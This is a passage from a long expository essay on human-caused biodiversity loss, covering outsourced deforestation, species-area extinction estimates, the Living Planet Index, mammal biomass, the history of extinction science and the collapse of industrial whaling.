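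Trade now also shifts deforestation between countries. In *Deforestation displaced*, Pendrill and colleagues (2019) traced forest cleared for farms and tree plantations between 2005 and 2013 to the products' buyers, and attributed 26% of it to foreign demand. Of those exports, 87% went to countries where deforestation was falling or forest was growing, including China, India and much of Europe. The imports offset about a third of the forest that the recovering countries had gained.

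The effect on animals looks larger for rich countries alone. Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove (2025), in *Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation*, mapped the ranges of 7,593 forest vertebrate species against the deforestation that 24 developed countries caused through imports between 2001 and 2015. On average, each country did 15 times as much damage to species' ranges abroad as at home. Together, their imports accounted for 13.3% of the range that forest vertebrates lost.

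Most tropical clearing still serves buyers in the country where it happens, so ending all imports by rich countries would not stop it. But growing forests in a rich country are weak evidence that its people have become more restrained, because they may be protecting animals at home while buying imports that displace animals abroad.

### Species that outlive their habitat

To estimate the size of an extinction debt, ecologists use a pattern they first described from surveys of islands and plots of different sizes. Larger areas hold more species, though not in proportion to their size. The usual formula is

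**S = cA^z**

where *S* is the number of species and *A* is the area. The constant *c* depends on the region and the kind of organism, and *z* describes how steeply the number of species rises with area. If clearing reduces a habitat from *A₀* to *A₁*, the constant cancels out, and the share of species that can survive is

**S₁ / S₀ = (A₁ / A₀)^z**

Ecologists often take *z* to be about 0.25. Losing 90% of the area then leaves 0.1^0.25 = 0.56 of the species, so about 44% eventually disappear.

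| Habitat lost | Species eventually lost (z = 0.25) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 99% | 68% |

Clearing the first hectares of habitat eliminates few species, but clearing the last remnants eliminates far more per hectare. The share of species lost also depends heavily on the species-area exponent, *z*. Losing 90% of the habitat eliminates 29% of the species if *z* is 0.15, and 55% if it is 0.35.

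Bird extinctions in eastern North America fit the formula when only the species that depended on its forest are counted. Settlers cleared about half of the forest, yet only four of its bird species died out, which at first seemed too few. Stuart Pimm and Robert Askins (1995) pointed out that most of the region's birds also lived elsewhere, so clearing this forest could not have wiped them out. Only 28 species depended on it, and the 16% loss the formula predicts would be between four and five of them.

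Those extinctions took time. A small population left in a fragment of forest may go on breeding for generations until a bad winter, a disease or a run of births with too few females ends it. Thomas Brooks and colleagues (1999) studied birds in fragments of Kenyan forest whose history they dated from old maps and photographs. They estimated that a fragment of about 1,000 hectares takes some 50 years to lose half the species it will eventually lose. At that rate, a quarter of the species in this extinction debt would still be there after a century.

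Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in *Species–area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011) that much of this debt does not exist. Ecologists draw the species–area curve by enlarging a survey area and noting when the first individual of each species appears. A species dies out only when people destroy the home of its last individual, which nearly always means clearing a larger area than it takes to find the first. Running the curve backwards to estimate extinctions is therefore a mistake unless the individuals of each species are scattered at random, and in practice they clump. The patches left after clearing are also usually spread over many places, so together they contain more species than a small survey plot in one place. Using mapped forest plots and the ranges of American birds, He and Hubbell found that the standard method could overstate extinctions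 by more than 160%.

Their mathematics is sound, but it counts only the species that lose their last individual when the habitat is cleared. A species with twelve survivors in an isolated wood still counts as present. Joel Rybicki and Ilkka Hanski (2013) simulated many species in landscapes that lost habitat, and continued the simulations after the loss. The method of He and Hubbell predicted the immediate extinctions well. The older formula predicted the eventual number of extinctions well when the remaining habitat formed one block, but predicted too few when the habitat was in scattered fragments.

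The 44% figure is thus best read as a rough long-term forecast for species that live nowhere else, assuming that nobody restores the habitat. If people replant the land between two fragments before the small populations die out, some of the species in the extinction debt will survive.

### What a 73% fall means

Changes in animal population sizes should reveal such losses earlier. The best-known measure is the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London runs with the conservation organisation WWF. The index covers only vertebrates, and a population usually means the animals of one species in one place. According to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026*, the populations in the index declined by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022.

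The 73% figure is the average decline across wildlife populations, not the share of wild animals lost. Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* that of the 35,803 populations in the data, 50% were declining, 43% were increasing and 7% were stable. The average decline can still be steep because it is calculated from a geometric mean of the changes.

Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 10 and another rises from 100 to 150. The first is now 0.1 times its old size and the second is 1.5 times. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.1 × 1.5, or 0.39, so the index falls by 61%. The total number of animals falls by only 20%, from 200 to 160.

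The index uses the geometric mean so that proportional gains and losses cancel out. If one population halves and another doubles, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, while the ordinary average is 1.25, which looks like growth. But the method ignores how many animals each population contains. If a colony of a million seabirds stays the same size and a group of ten rhinos shrinks to one, the index for the pair falls by 68%, though only nine animals have gone. That may be the right measure for someone worried about rhinos, but it is a poor guide to how much wildlife there is.

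The Living Planet Index gives more weight to groups and regions with many species, since otherwise the well-studied birds and mammals of Europe and North America would dominate. This weighting makes the index more representative, but it also lets a few hundred records from the tropics change the result substantially. Figures from different editions cannot be compared, because the underlying data change. The 2022 edition reported a fall of 69% and the next two reported 73%, mainly because the compilers had added new populations and dropped species living outside their native range, which changed the estimates all the way back to 1970.

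Several ecologists think the headline exaggerates the decline. In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, Brian Leung and colleagues (2020) found that fewer than 3% of the populations drove the average fall, and that the rest showed a slight increase. Anna Toszogyova and colleagues (2024) found that several steps in the calculation bias it towards decline, including the way it handles counts of zero.

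In the 2022 edition, the compilers answered the first criticism by removing the most extreme increases as well as the most extreme decreases. With a tenth of the data removed, the average still fell by well over half. This is a fairer test than removing only the worst declines, and it shows that a few extreme declines cannot explain the whole fall. It does not address a bias in the calculation. Even if the critics' result held, it would be little comfort, because the populations they excluded are real and include a disproportionate number of large animals.

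The starting date matters as much as the method. Western Europeans had cleared most of their old forests and killed most of their wolves and bears long before the index begins in 1970, so Europe had little left to lose and scores well. The split between rising and falling populations is more useful here than the average because it shows that decline is common but not inevitable, which is why WWF emphasises the recoveries. The split alone doesn't show whether people helped the growing populations or whether those species simply do well on altered land, as deer and crows often do.

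### The weight of wild mammals

Measuring biomass, the combined weight of all the living members of a group, avoids some of these problems. It counts a whale for more than a mouse and doesn't require averaging percentages. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon, Milo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

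The researchers' institute, the Weizmann Institute of Science, put the fall more strongly in a press release, *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). It gives a present weight of 60 million tonnes, which would be a fall of about 70%. The paper's cautious wording is safer, since nobody counted most wild mammals in 1850. According to the release, the African elephants of 1850 alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do today.

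Whales and other sea mammals account for most of the lost biomass. Their total fell from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, mainly because of industrial hunting, despite a modest recovery in recent decades. Only about 2% of marine mammal species died out over the same period, so extinction counts alone greatly understate the harm people did to them.

Even today's total is hard to estimate. An earlier study by the same group put wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes, using published population estimates for the species that matter most to the total. Luca Santini and two colleagues objected that such estimates are inconsistent and suggested multiplying local densities by the area of each species' range. For just 158 species, that gave 55 million tonnes. In *Reply to Santini et al* (2024), Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues answered that biologists usually measure density where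 animals are plentiful. Applying those densities to the whole range would imply 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every Australian and ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts count. The reply is convincing for these closely watched species. Even with Santini's 55 million tonnes, wild mammals would make up only about 8% of the weight of all mammals.

Wild mammals make up 5% of the world's mammal biomass, by the usual estimate. People make up 36% and livestock and pets 59%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Cattle alone account for 38%. In total, dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals, and farmed pigs about as much as all sea mammals. Poultry probably also outweigh wild birds, though estimates for wild birds range from 5 million to 24 million tonnes.

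Most of the shift in these shares came from growth in the weight of people and their animals, so the shares are not a measure of how much wildlife people have destroyed. In the 1850s, people and their animals weighed as much as wild mammals, and they now weigh about 18 times as much. If wild mammals had kept their 1850s weight, the ratio would still have risen to about 5.5. Fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops let people support far more mammals than the land had ever carried, and nearly all of the additional ones are people or their animals.

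## Did ecological knowledge come before restraint?

Nobody in the 1850s could have estimated the weight of the world's wild mammals, and only a few decades earlier many educated people had doubted that a species could die out. If knowledge makes people gentler, restraint should have followed each discovery about the damage to wildlife, but it did so only sometimes. People also showed restraint without any science, and hunters and collectors used science to find their prey.

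### The discovery of extinction

Many eighteenth-century naturalists believed that neither God nor nature would let a species disappear. Thomas Jefferson hoped explorers would find living mammoths in the American West. The French anatomist Georges Cuvier undermined this belief with *Mémoire sur les espèces d’éléphans vivantes et fossiles* (1799), which he first read to the Institut National in Paris in January 1796. By comparing bones, he showed that African and Indian elephants are separate species and that the mammoth belongs to neither. Explorers were unlikely to have missed such a large animal, so the species had almost certainly died out. According to the Linda Hall Library, he extended the argument to the mastodon and a giant ground sloth.

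Cuvier blamed extinctions on natural catastrophes, so his proof that they happened gave nobody a reason to stop hunting. Some people already knew from experience that a species could vanish. According to a study of oral tradition by Priscilla Wehi and colleagues (2018), Māori sayings use the moa as an image of complete loss, and in the nineteenth century Māori used it to express their fear that they too would disappear.

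European naturalists came to recognise the human role in extinction mainly through the dodo, a flightless bird that Dutch sailors found on Mauritius in 1598 and that was extinct within a century. Strickland and Melville, in *The Dodo and Its Kindred* (1848), called the dodo and its relatives the first clearly attested case of people destroying species. Hugh Strickland, who wrote the historical part, regretted such losses but thought them "inevitable" as the human population grew, and he took comfort in God's command to subdue the earth. He believed that naturalists who could not save a dying species had a duty to preserve knowledge of it. The historian Harriet Ritvo notes that Strickland, like most early commentators, did not criticise the people who did the killing (Ritvo, in *Extinction*).

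Strickland also listed animals that he expected to disappear soon, including the European bison, which the Russian tsar was protecting in a single forest, the kiwis and the kākāpō of New Zealand, and a parrot from the Norfolk Island group that survived only in cages. The parrot soon died out. The others survive because later generations decided to protect them, although the kākāpō fell to about 50 birds in the 1990s. Strickland understood the process as well as anyone in Europe, but he was wrong to think that nobody could stop it.

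The zoologist Alfred Newton drew a different conclusion from similar evidence. In 1858 he and John Wolley travelled to Iceland hoping to collect great auks, and Newton wanted to catch a live one for London Zoo, according to the London Review of Books. Bad weather kept them from the island of Eldey, and they learned that nobody had seen a great auk for years. Newton came to see that people had played a large part in the bird's extinction. He spent the rest of his life trying to save other birds from extinction, according to The New York Review of Books.

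Cowles (2012), in *A Victorian extinction*, argues that Newton treated extinction as a process scientists could study as it happened, and that he made extinction, rather than cruelty, the focus of animal protection. From 1868 Newton campaigned for a close season, a ban on killing animals while they breed. The British Association for the Advancement of Science formed a committee to pursue this, and Parliament gave seabirds some protection in 1869.

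Newton is the best early example of a scientist whose research made him want to protect animals, but he had help from people with other motives. His committee cited as precedents existing laws against cruelty, which came from campaigners who objected to suffering. The women who founded what became the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds in 1889 were protesting against the slaughter of birds to decorate hats, and their concern did not depend on a theory of extinction.

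George Perkins Marsh, an American diplomat, made a case based more on self-interest in *Man and Nature* (1864). He argued that the peoples of the Mediterranean had ruined their land by clearing its forests, which dried up springs and let the soil wash away. Americans, he wrote, were repeating the mistake. Two years later the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel coined the word "ecology" for the study of how living things relate to their surroundings.

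### A late-growing science

British ecologists founded the first national ecological society in 1913, and the Americans followed in 1915. The American society's journal, *Ecology*, dates from 1920, according to PLOS. Recorded extinctions had probably peaked by then, so organised ecology cannot explain why they began to fall.

Early ecologists also disagreed about whether to defend what they studied. In 1917 the Ecological Society of America formed a committee under Victor Shelford to identify natural areas worth preserving. By the mid-1940s many members thought lobbying would compromise the society as a scientific body, and the society ended the committee's work. In 1946 Shelford and others set up a separate group, which became The Nature Conservancy.

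The IUCN published its first Red Data Books, the forerunners of the Red List, in the 1960s. In 1985 the biologist Michael Soulé described conservation biology as a "crisis discipline", whose practitioners must often act before they have all the facts. In *Trends in ecology and conservation over eight decades*, Anderson, Elsen and colleagues (2021) used half a billion words from 52 journals to trace ecology's wider shift from a largely descriptive science of natural history towards applied environmental problems.

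The number of papers then grew quickly. Caldwell, Hobbs and colleagues (2024), in *Global trends and biases in biodiversity conservation research*, counted articles in four leading conservation journals. *Progress of Ecological Restoration Research Based on Bibliometric Analysis* tracked research on repairing damaged habitats. For comparison, *Invasive species denialism* gives combined totals for biology, environmental science and earth science.

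| Type of article | Period | Growth in yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Four conservation journals | 1980–2020 | 35 times |
| Ecological restoration | 1997–2021 | 22 times (131 to 2,936) |
| Biology, environmental and earth sciences | 1990–2016 | 3 times (226,626 to 699,041) |

The 35-fold rise overstates the growth of the field, because three of the four journals did not exist in 1980. Conservation research still grew much faster than science in general. Ecology as a whole was also a large field by this time, with nearly 248,000 articles in 137 leading journals between 1988 and 2017, according to *Measuring popularity of ecological topics in a temporal dynamical knowledge network*.

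Losses did not fall in step with the growth in research. Recorded extinctions began to fall decades before the research boom. During the boom, wildlife populations declined on average, and habitat loss caused a growing share of extinctions. Deforestation slowed, but by much less than publications grew. This doesn't show that the research was useless, since the losses might have been worse without it, but it makes it hard to believe that restraint rises steadily with knowledge.

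### Restraint without ecology

In the third century BC the emperor Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent, issued rules about the treatment of animals in inscriptions on rocks and pillars. One inscription says that vast numbers of animals used to be killed in his kitchens every day, but now only two peacocks and, on some days, a deer. Another forbids killing parrots, bats, tortoises and many other creatures, along with all four-footed animals that are neither useful nor edible. This last rule was easy to follow, but he also protected nursing sows and ewes, which people did eat, and banned burning forests to kill the animals in them. His motives were moral and religious. Nobody knows how well his subjects obeyed, and Ashoka wrote that persuasion had achieved more than his regulations.

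Johan Colding and Carl Folke (1997) collected about 70 taboos on using particular species and found that roughly 30% covered animals that the IUCN listed as threatened. Few of the taboos had begun as conservation measures. People avoided an animal because it was poisonous or sacred, or because they considered it an ancestor. Similar beliefs can also lead people to kill animals. Many villagers in Madagascar refuse to hunt the indri, a large lemur that appears in their stories as a relative of humans, but people elsewhere on the island kill the aye-aye, another lemur, on sight because they think it brings death.

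Religious belief can also preserve whole habitats. Farmers in the highlands of northern Ethiopia have cleared nearly all the native forest except groves around Orthodox churches. Peter Scull and colleagues (2017) compared aerial photographs from 1938 with recent images and found that the groves had largely persisted, though eucalyptus now grows in some of them. Worshippers protect the groves because the trees surround a holy place. Any benefit to the birds and insects there is incidental, so the groves are evidence of restraint but not of benevolence towards animals.

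The best measurements come from land that Indigenous peoples own or manage. Richard Schuster and colleagues (2019) used maps of species' ranges to compare such land with official protected areas in Australia, Brazil and Canada. Indigenous land had at least as many vertebrate species in all three countries. Range maps show where a species could live, but not how many animals are there. Jocelyne Sze and colleagues (2022) compared forest loss across the tropics on Indigenous land and on unprotected land that was similarly remote and similarly suited to farming. Deforestation was about a fifth lower on the Indigenous land.

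Lower deforestation in Indigenous territories may partly reflect residents' power to keep other people out. Outsiders do much of the clearing in the Brazilian Amazon. Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi (2020) found that deforestation in Indigenous territories there fell only after the government granted full property rights. Many residents had presumably wanted to keep their forests all along but lacked the legal power to do so.

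Other societies without modern science were much more destructive. The settlers who wiped out the moa and hundreds of other island birds must have known a great deal about them. The evidence is also biased, because researchers can study only the groves and taboos that lasted, which are the ones most likely to have worked. Many people in communities with successful taboos know more about local animals than visiting scientists do, so these communities are not ignorant of ecology. Their record suggests that people can restrain themselves without scientific ecology, but judging by the extinction of the moa, close local knowledge does not guarantee restraint.

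### Knowledge in the hands of hunters

In November 1741 a Russian expedition was shipwrecked on what is now Bering Island, between Kamchatka and Alaska. Its naturalist, Georg Steller, found an enormous relative of the manatee grazing on kelp in the shallows. He measured it, dissected it, and described its behaviour with evident sympathy. When the crew hooked one, others tried to free it, and a male returned two days in a row to a dead female on the beach. Steller also recorded how to catch the animals and that they tasted good.

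The survivors brought home valuable sea otter skins and news of the islands. Fur hunters followed and lived on sea cow meat. In 1755 a mining engineer named Yakovlev, who had seen the animals disappear from a neighbouring island, asked the authorities in Kamchatka to restrict the hunt, but no restriction followed. The last report of a living sea cow dates from 1768, 27 years after Steller first saw one.

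Samuel Turvey and Claire Risley (2006) used the expeditions' hunting records to model the population and estimated that hunters killed sea cows at more than seven times the sustainable rate. Many wounded animals escaped and died at sea, so much of the meat was wasted. The hunters probably learned about the islands from returning sailors, not from Steller's Latin treatise. Steller understood the species best and had seen how its members behaved towards one another, but the hunters learned from the expedition where to find food.

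Scientific interest can become a motive for killing, as it did with the great auk. In 1785 the trader George Cartwright warned that crews were destroying the great auks of Funk Island, off Newfoundland, for their feathers. According to Pálsson's *How an Icelandic Bird Led to the Discovery of Human-Caused Extinction*, the bird was so rare by the 1830s that William Proctor, who kept Durham University's bird collection, travelled to Iceland twice, partly to look for it. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006) note in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* that ornithologists and museum administrators were among the collectors eager for the last skins and eggs.

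Courchamp and colleagues added the demand for rarity to a standard economic model of hunting. In the model, the cost of catching one animal is

**cost per animal = c / (qx)**

where *c* is the cost of a day's hunting, *q* measures how easy the species is to catch, and *x* is the number of animals left. As *x* falls, each remaining animal takes longer to find. If the price stays the same, hunters eventually lose money and stop, and the species can recover. But if buyers pay more for rare animals, the price can overtake the cost again. The figures below are invented, with *c/q* set at $10,000.

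| Animals left | Cost of catching one | Fixed price | Price that rises with rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| 80 | $125 | $100 | $110 |
| 40 | $250 | $100 | $400 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $100 | $5,000 |

With 80 animals left, hunting loses money at either price. If a harsh winter then reduces the population to 40, hunting still loses money at the fixed price, but the rising price makes it profitable again and keeps it profitable until the species is extinct.

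Real prices fit the assumption fairly well. Collectors pay more for rarer butterflies of a given size in Papua New Guinea, and trophy hunters pay more for rarer wild sheep and goats. These correlations don't show whether buyers want rarity itself. *Fatal attraction*, a follow-up study from 2009, tested this on zoo visitors, who spent more time and effort to see animals that the researchers had presented as rare. This shows a taste for rarity, but the visitors only looked at the animals, so the result may not apply to people who pay to have them killed.

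Officially declaring a species endangered may even encourage illegal trade in it. Courchamp and colleagues looked at 133 species that governments had moved onto the strictest list of CITES, the treaty on international wildlife trade. For 44 of them, there was no record of illegal trade. Of the other 89, 23 had a marked peak in illegal trade within about a year of the change, perhaps because governments announce such proposals months in advance and smugglers rush to beat the ban. A surge in trade may also have prompted governments to tighten the rules. Even if the listings caused the peaks, most of the species had no such peak, so the finding supports enforcing bans quickly, not keeping quiet about endangered species.

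Publishing a discovery can endanger the species. Soon after biologists described a turtle from the Indonesian island of Roti and a gecko from southeastern China, pet dealers were asking $1,500 to $2,000 for each animal. Hunters nearly wiped out the turtle in the wild and eliminated the gecko from the place where it was first found. Lindenmayer and Scheele (2017), in *Do not publish*, report that poachers have targeted more than 20 newly described reptile species, some within months of publication. Their own research permits in Australia required them to upload sightings of the rare pink-tailed worm-lizard to a public database, and soon people looking for the lizard were trespassing on farms and damaging its rocky habitat.

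Lindenmayer and Scheele recommend withholding the locations of species with a high market value while telling the relevant government agencies. For species at moderate risk, scientists could publish only an approximate area. Conservationists would then have fewer precise records to use when opposing building projects on land where endangered animals live. But some journals, including *Zootaxa*, have already published descriptions of new species without giving the species' locations.

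### What scientists study and what managers use

Ecologists know far more about some animals than others. Pollo and Kasumovic (2026), in *Taxonomic Bias Persists in Ecology and Evolution Research Despite Decades of Concern*, used software to identify the animals in nearly 1.4 million papers. Vertebrates appeared in 53.9% of the papers that mentioned animals but make up only 4.7% of known animal species. Their overall share of papers has hardly changed in 25 years, despite biologists' complaints about the imbalance throughout that time. Papers on vertebrates also received 43% more mentions online than papers on invertebrates in the same journals.

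Researchers pay especially close attention to birds and mammals. *Taxonomic bias and international biodiversity conservation research* counted 17.1 conservation papers for every mammal species on the Red List and 0.9 for every invertebrate species. Caldwell and colleagues found that just 27 species appear in 8.5% of the articles in the four journals they studied. Six of the 27 are domestic animals. About half are either at low risk of extinction or missing from the Red List, so extinction risk does not explain the choice.

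Well-studied animals tend to be popular, but this doesn't show whether the study or the affection came first, since each can lead to the other. *Drivers of Taxonomic Bias in Ecology and Evolution*, a survey of animal-behaviour researchers, found that emotion affects which animals they choose, along with scientific reasons and circumstance. People who already love tigers fund and carry out research on them. Many invertebrates attract research because they cause problems for people. Ticks, for instance, make up 0.08% of arachnid species but appear in a fifth of the papers that study arachnids alongside other animals.

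Even good research may never reach the people who manage land. Carmel, Kent and colleagues (2013), in *Trends in Ecological Research during the Last Three Decades*, found that only 9% of ecology articles in the 1980s tried to solve a practical problem, compared with 21% in the 2000s. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *Bibliometric analysis of status quo of conservation biology in China*, found many surveys of species and genetic diversity but too few studies of how to protect them.

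Andrew Knight and colleagues (2008) asked scientists what happened after they published plans showing which areas most needed protection. About two-thirds of the plans led to no action, mainly because the researchers had never worked out how anyone would carry them out. William Sutherland and colleagues (2004) asked people who managed English wetlands how they made decisions. Most cited common sense, experience or advice from other managers, and only about 2% of the sources they named were scientific papers. Some of that experience was surely sound, but however much ecologists publish, managers cannot act on research they never see.

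Robert May, a British ecologist, thought the larger failure was a lack of will. In *Q&A* (May, 2012), he wrote that humans differ from every earlier cause of mass extinction because they understand what is happening and could change course, but that "we show few signs of doing so". Efforts to conserve the numbat and the kākāpō are exceptions, but they required little of most people.

### Where knowledge came first

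The clearest cases of knowledge leading to restraint involve harm that nobody intended. In the 1950s British peregrine falcons began breaking their own eggs. Derek Ratcliffe, a government biologist, weighed and measured eggs in old collections and reported in 1967 that the shells had suddenly become thinner around 1947, soon after farmers began using the pesticide DDT. Later experiments confirmed that a breakdown product of DDT thins some birds' eggshells. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and peregrines recovered there and in Britain.

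Kindness could not have saved the peregrines before somebody discovered that DDT was causing their eggs to break. Farmers gained nothing from the broken eggs, and they had other insecticides, some of which worked better because many pests had become resistant to DDT. Knowledge can change behaviour quickly when it reveals harm that people never chose to cause and can avoid fairly cheaply.

Sea cow hunters, feather merchants and reptile dealers, by contrast, made their living from the harm. Knowing more about the animals helped them find and price their prey. Where such people were eventually stopped, the scientific case usually came alongside moral objections, religious rules or a community's power to defend its land, and often after them. Bird protection had laws and a popular following before ecologists formed their first professional society. Ecological knowledge has more often accompanied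 restraint than preceded it. Ecologists have been indispensable in showing people how to protect a species, but their discoveries have seldom been enough to make people stop harming one for profit.

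## What ended most industrial whaling?

Scientists' warnings about whaling, the whalers' response and the later whale numbers are all well documented. The stakes were also unusually high, because industrial hunting is the main reason the combined weight of sea mammals has fallen by more than two-thirds since 1850.

### How whalers caught up with the fastest whales

Whalers in the age of sail chased whales in rowing boats. They could catch right and sperm whales, which usually float when dead, but blue and fin whales outran the boats and sank when killed. In the 1860s the Norwegian Svend Foyn mounted a cannon on a steam-powered catcher boat and fired harpoons with a grenade in the tip. A winch hauled up the sinking carcass, and the crew pumped it full of air to keep it afloat.

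Catchers still had to tow whales to a shore station or a sheltered bay. From 1925, factory ships with a ramp at the stern let crews haul whales aboard and boil them down in the open ocean, beyond any government's waters. In the 1930–31 season, whalers killed more than 29,000 blue whales in the Antarctic.

*Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimated that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, more than 2 million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. By mid-1962 they had killed as many sperm whales as whalers took in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined, according to Boston Magazine's *New Bedford Scientist*.

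Chemistry helped keep the whaling industry going. Kerosene had begun to replace whale oil in lamps in the 1850s, but early in the twentieth century manufacturers learned to harden liquid oils with hydrogen, which let them make margarine and soap from whale oil. According to an FAO study of whale catches, even Japan, where people had long eaten whale meat, expanded into the Antarctic for the oil.

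### A quota counted in blue whales

The whaling industry was first worried about producing too much oil. To limit production, whalers began counting their catch in "blue whale units" in 1931, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham in *Too Much Is Never Enough*. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, because each of these yielded about the same amount of oil.

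In 1946 fifteen countries signed the convention that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The convention's stated purpose was to conserve whales and so allow "the orderly development of the whaling industry". The commission kept the blue whale unit and set one annual limit for the whole Antarctic, which whalers could fill with almost any mix of species. A member that formally objected to a decision did not have to follow it, and each country inspected its own ships.

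A limit set in these units can look sustainable while blue whales decline. Suppose an ocean holds 1,000 blue whales and 20,000 fin whales, worth 11,000 units, and both species grow by 5% a year. A limit of 550 units looks sustainable because it equals the yearly growth. But a blue whale takes about as long to kill as a fin whale and yields twice the oil, so gunners shoot every blue whale they meet. If they find a fifth of the blue whales each year and fill the rest of the limit with fin whales, the blue whale population falls by 15% a year.

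| | Blue whales | Fin whales | Total stock in units | Blue whales killed that year | Fin whales killed that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 200 | 700 |
| After 10 years | 197 | 21,606 | 11,000 | 39 | 1,021 |
| After 20 years | 39 | 21,922 | 11,000 | 8 | 1,084 |

The total number of units never changes, so an official who looked only at that total would see nothing wrong. A fleet that hunted only blue whales would have gone bankrupt long before the last one died. Here, income from fin whales pays for the voyage, so the gunners go on killing blue whales whenever they come across them.

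### A decade of ignored advice

Whaling countries knew before the Second World War that blue whales and humpbacks were in trouble. In 1954 the commission's scientists recommended cutting the Antarctic limit from 15,500 units to 14,500, and members refused to cut even 500. They accepted 15,000 the next year, but seven countries objected to a further cut. By 1957 nearly all the scientists agreed that whalers were seriously depleting the fin whale too. The Dutch delegation disagreed, arguing that the estimates were too uncertain, and in 1958 it proposed raising the limit to 16,000.

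The countries were also racing one another, because the convention prohibited the commission from giving each country its own share. Every fleet tried to catch as much as possible before the shared limit was reached, a race that members called the "Whaling Olympics". The five main whaling countries spent years negotiating shares outside the commission, and Norway and the Netherlands temporarily left the commission during the dispute. The commission suspended the Antarctic limit for 1960–61 and 1961–62, according to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics (1963). The world catch peaked at about 66,000 whales in each of those seasons, though figures from Statistics Norway show that growing catches of sperm whales outside the Antarctic contributed most to the increase.

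The commission then asked three independent experts, Douglas Chapman, Sidney Holt and Kay Radway Allen, to assess the Antarctic stocks. This Committee of Three based its estimates on the ages of dead whales and the number of whales each boat caught per day of hunting. If boats catch half as many whales per day as before, there are probably about half as many left. The committee forecast that the fleets would catch only about 14,000 fin whales in 1963–64, which proved almost exactly right.

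In 1963 the scientific advisers called for immediate, drastic cuts and warned that the blue whale might be past recovery. Japan rejected the report, according to Humane Society International, a campaign group. The whaling commission reduced the limit from 15,000 units to 10,000. It also closed most Antarctic waters to blue whaling but left a large area of the southern Indian Ocean open, according to the rule changes in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties. In 1964–65 the Antarctic fleets reported only 20 blue whales, and the whaling commission then closed the remaining area. Eleven years after refusing a far milder cut, members lowered the overall limit to 4,500 units for 1965–66.

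Better science might not have changed whalers' minds. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that even a single owner with perfect knowledge of a whale population could make the most money by exterminating it. If whales multiply at 5% a year and other investments earn 10% or more, the owner makes more by killing the whales and investing the proceeds than by leaving them to breed, as long as catching the last ones is still profitable. Competition between countries strengthened this incentive, because if one fleet spared a whale, another would probably kill it.

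### The catches nobody reported

The scientists also relied on false catch figures. Ivashchenko and Clapham used declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers to reconstruct what Soviet fleets actually caught from the 1930s to the 1980s. They estimate that the fleets caught about 534,000 whales and that the government concealed nearly 179,000 of them. The largest gaps between reported and actual catches were in the Antarctic, where Soviet crews killed thousands of whales from species that the commission had restricted or protected.

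| Soviet Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue whales | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sei whales | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |

Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in the 1959–60 and 1960–61 seasons. So few remained that shore stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close.

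The crews were meeting production targets that state planners set without regard to how many whales were left. The planners often raised the next target to match the last catch. Whalers who met the target earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary. Scientists on board saw the result clearly, and a fleet report from the early 1960s described three humpback stocks as "almost completely wiped out".

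Some officials tried to enforce the rules. In 1968 the factory ship *Dalniy Vostok* received two telegrams at the same time, one with an order to stop taking undersized sperm whales and the other with a suggestion to add 12,000 tons to the season's target. Inspectors threatened the captains, who began to avoid nursing mothers and caught nothing for three days. The ministry then told the inspectors to help meet the target, and the killing resumed. The people involved had knowledge, and even scruples, but they put the targets first.

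False reports also led the commission to make a harmful rule. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed many small female sperm whales and recorded them as males. The commission believed that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 metres to 9.2. This encouraged whalers to kill more females, which were already scarce.

Norway proposed putting international observers on factory ships in the 1950s, but Soviet delegates, often with Japanese help, delayed the scheme until 1972. Many people at the commission suspected cheating, though probably not on such a scale. The truth came out after the Soviet Union collapsed, when a Russian scientist admitted it to an audience of 1,500 marine mammal researchers, according to the foreword to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by Berzin, a scientist who had worked with the fleets.

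### Why the moratorium passed in 1982

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Most industrial whaling had already ended by then. The yearly catch had fallen by about four-fifths, from a peak of about 66,000 whales to roughly 13,000.

Depleted whale stocks and cheap substitutes explain most of this earlier fall. Britain gave up Antarctic whaling in 1963, the Netherlands in 1964 and Norway in 1968, because their fleets could no longer find enough whales to cover their costs. Margarine makers could buy plenty of vegetable oil instead of whale oil. As with insulin, people had less to gain from harming the animals, so the decline did not require them to become more restrained. Japan and the Soviet Union continued longest because Japan had a market for the meat and Soviet fleets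 did not have to make a profit.

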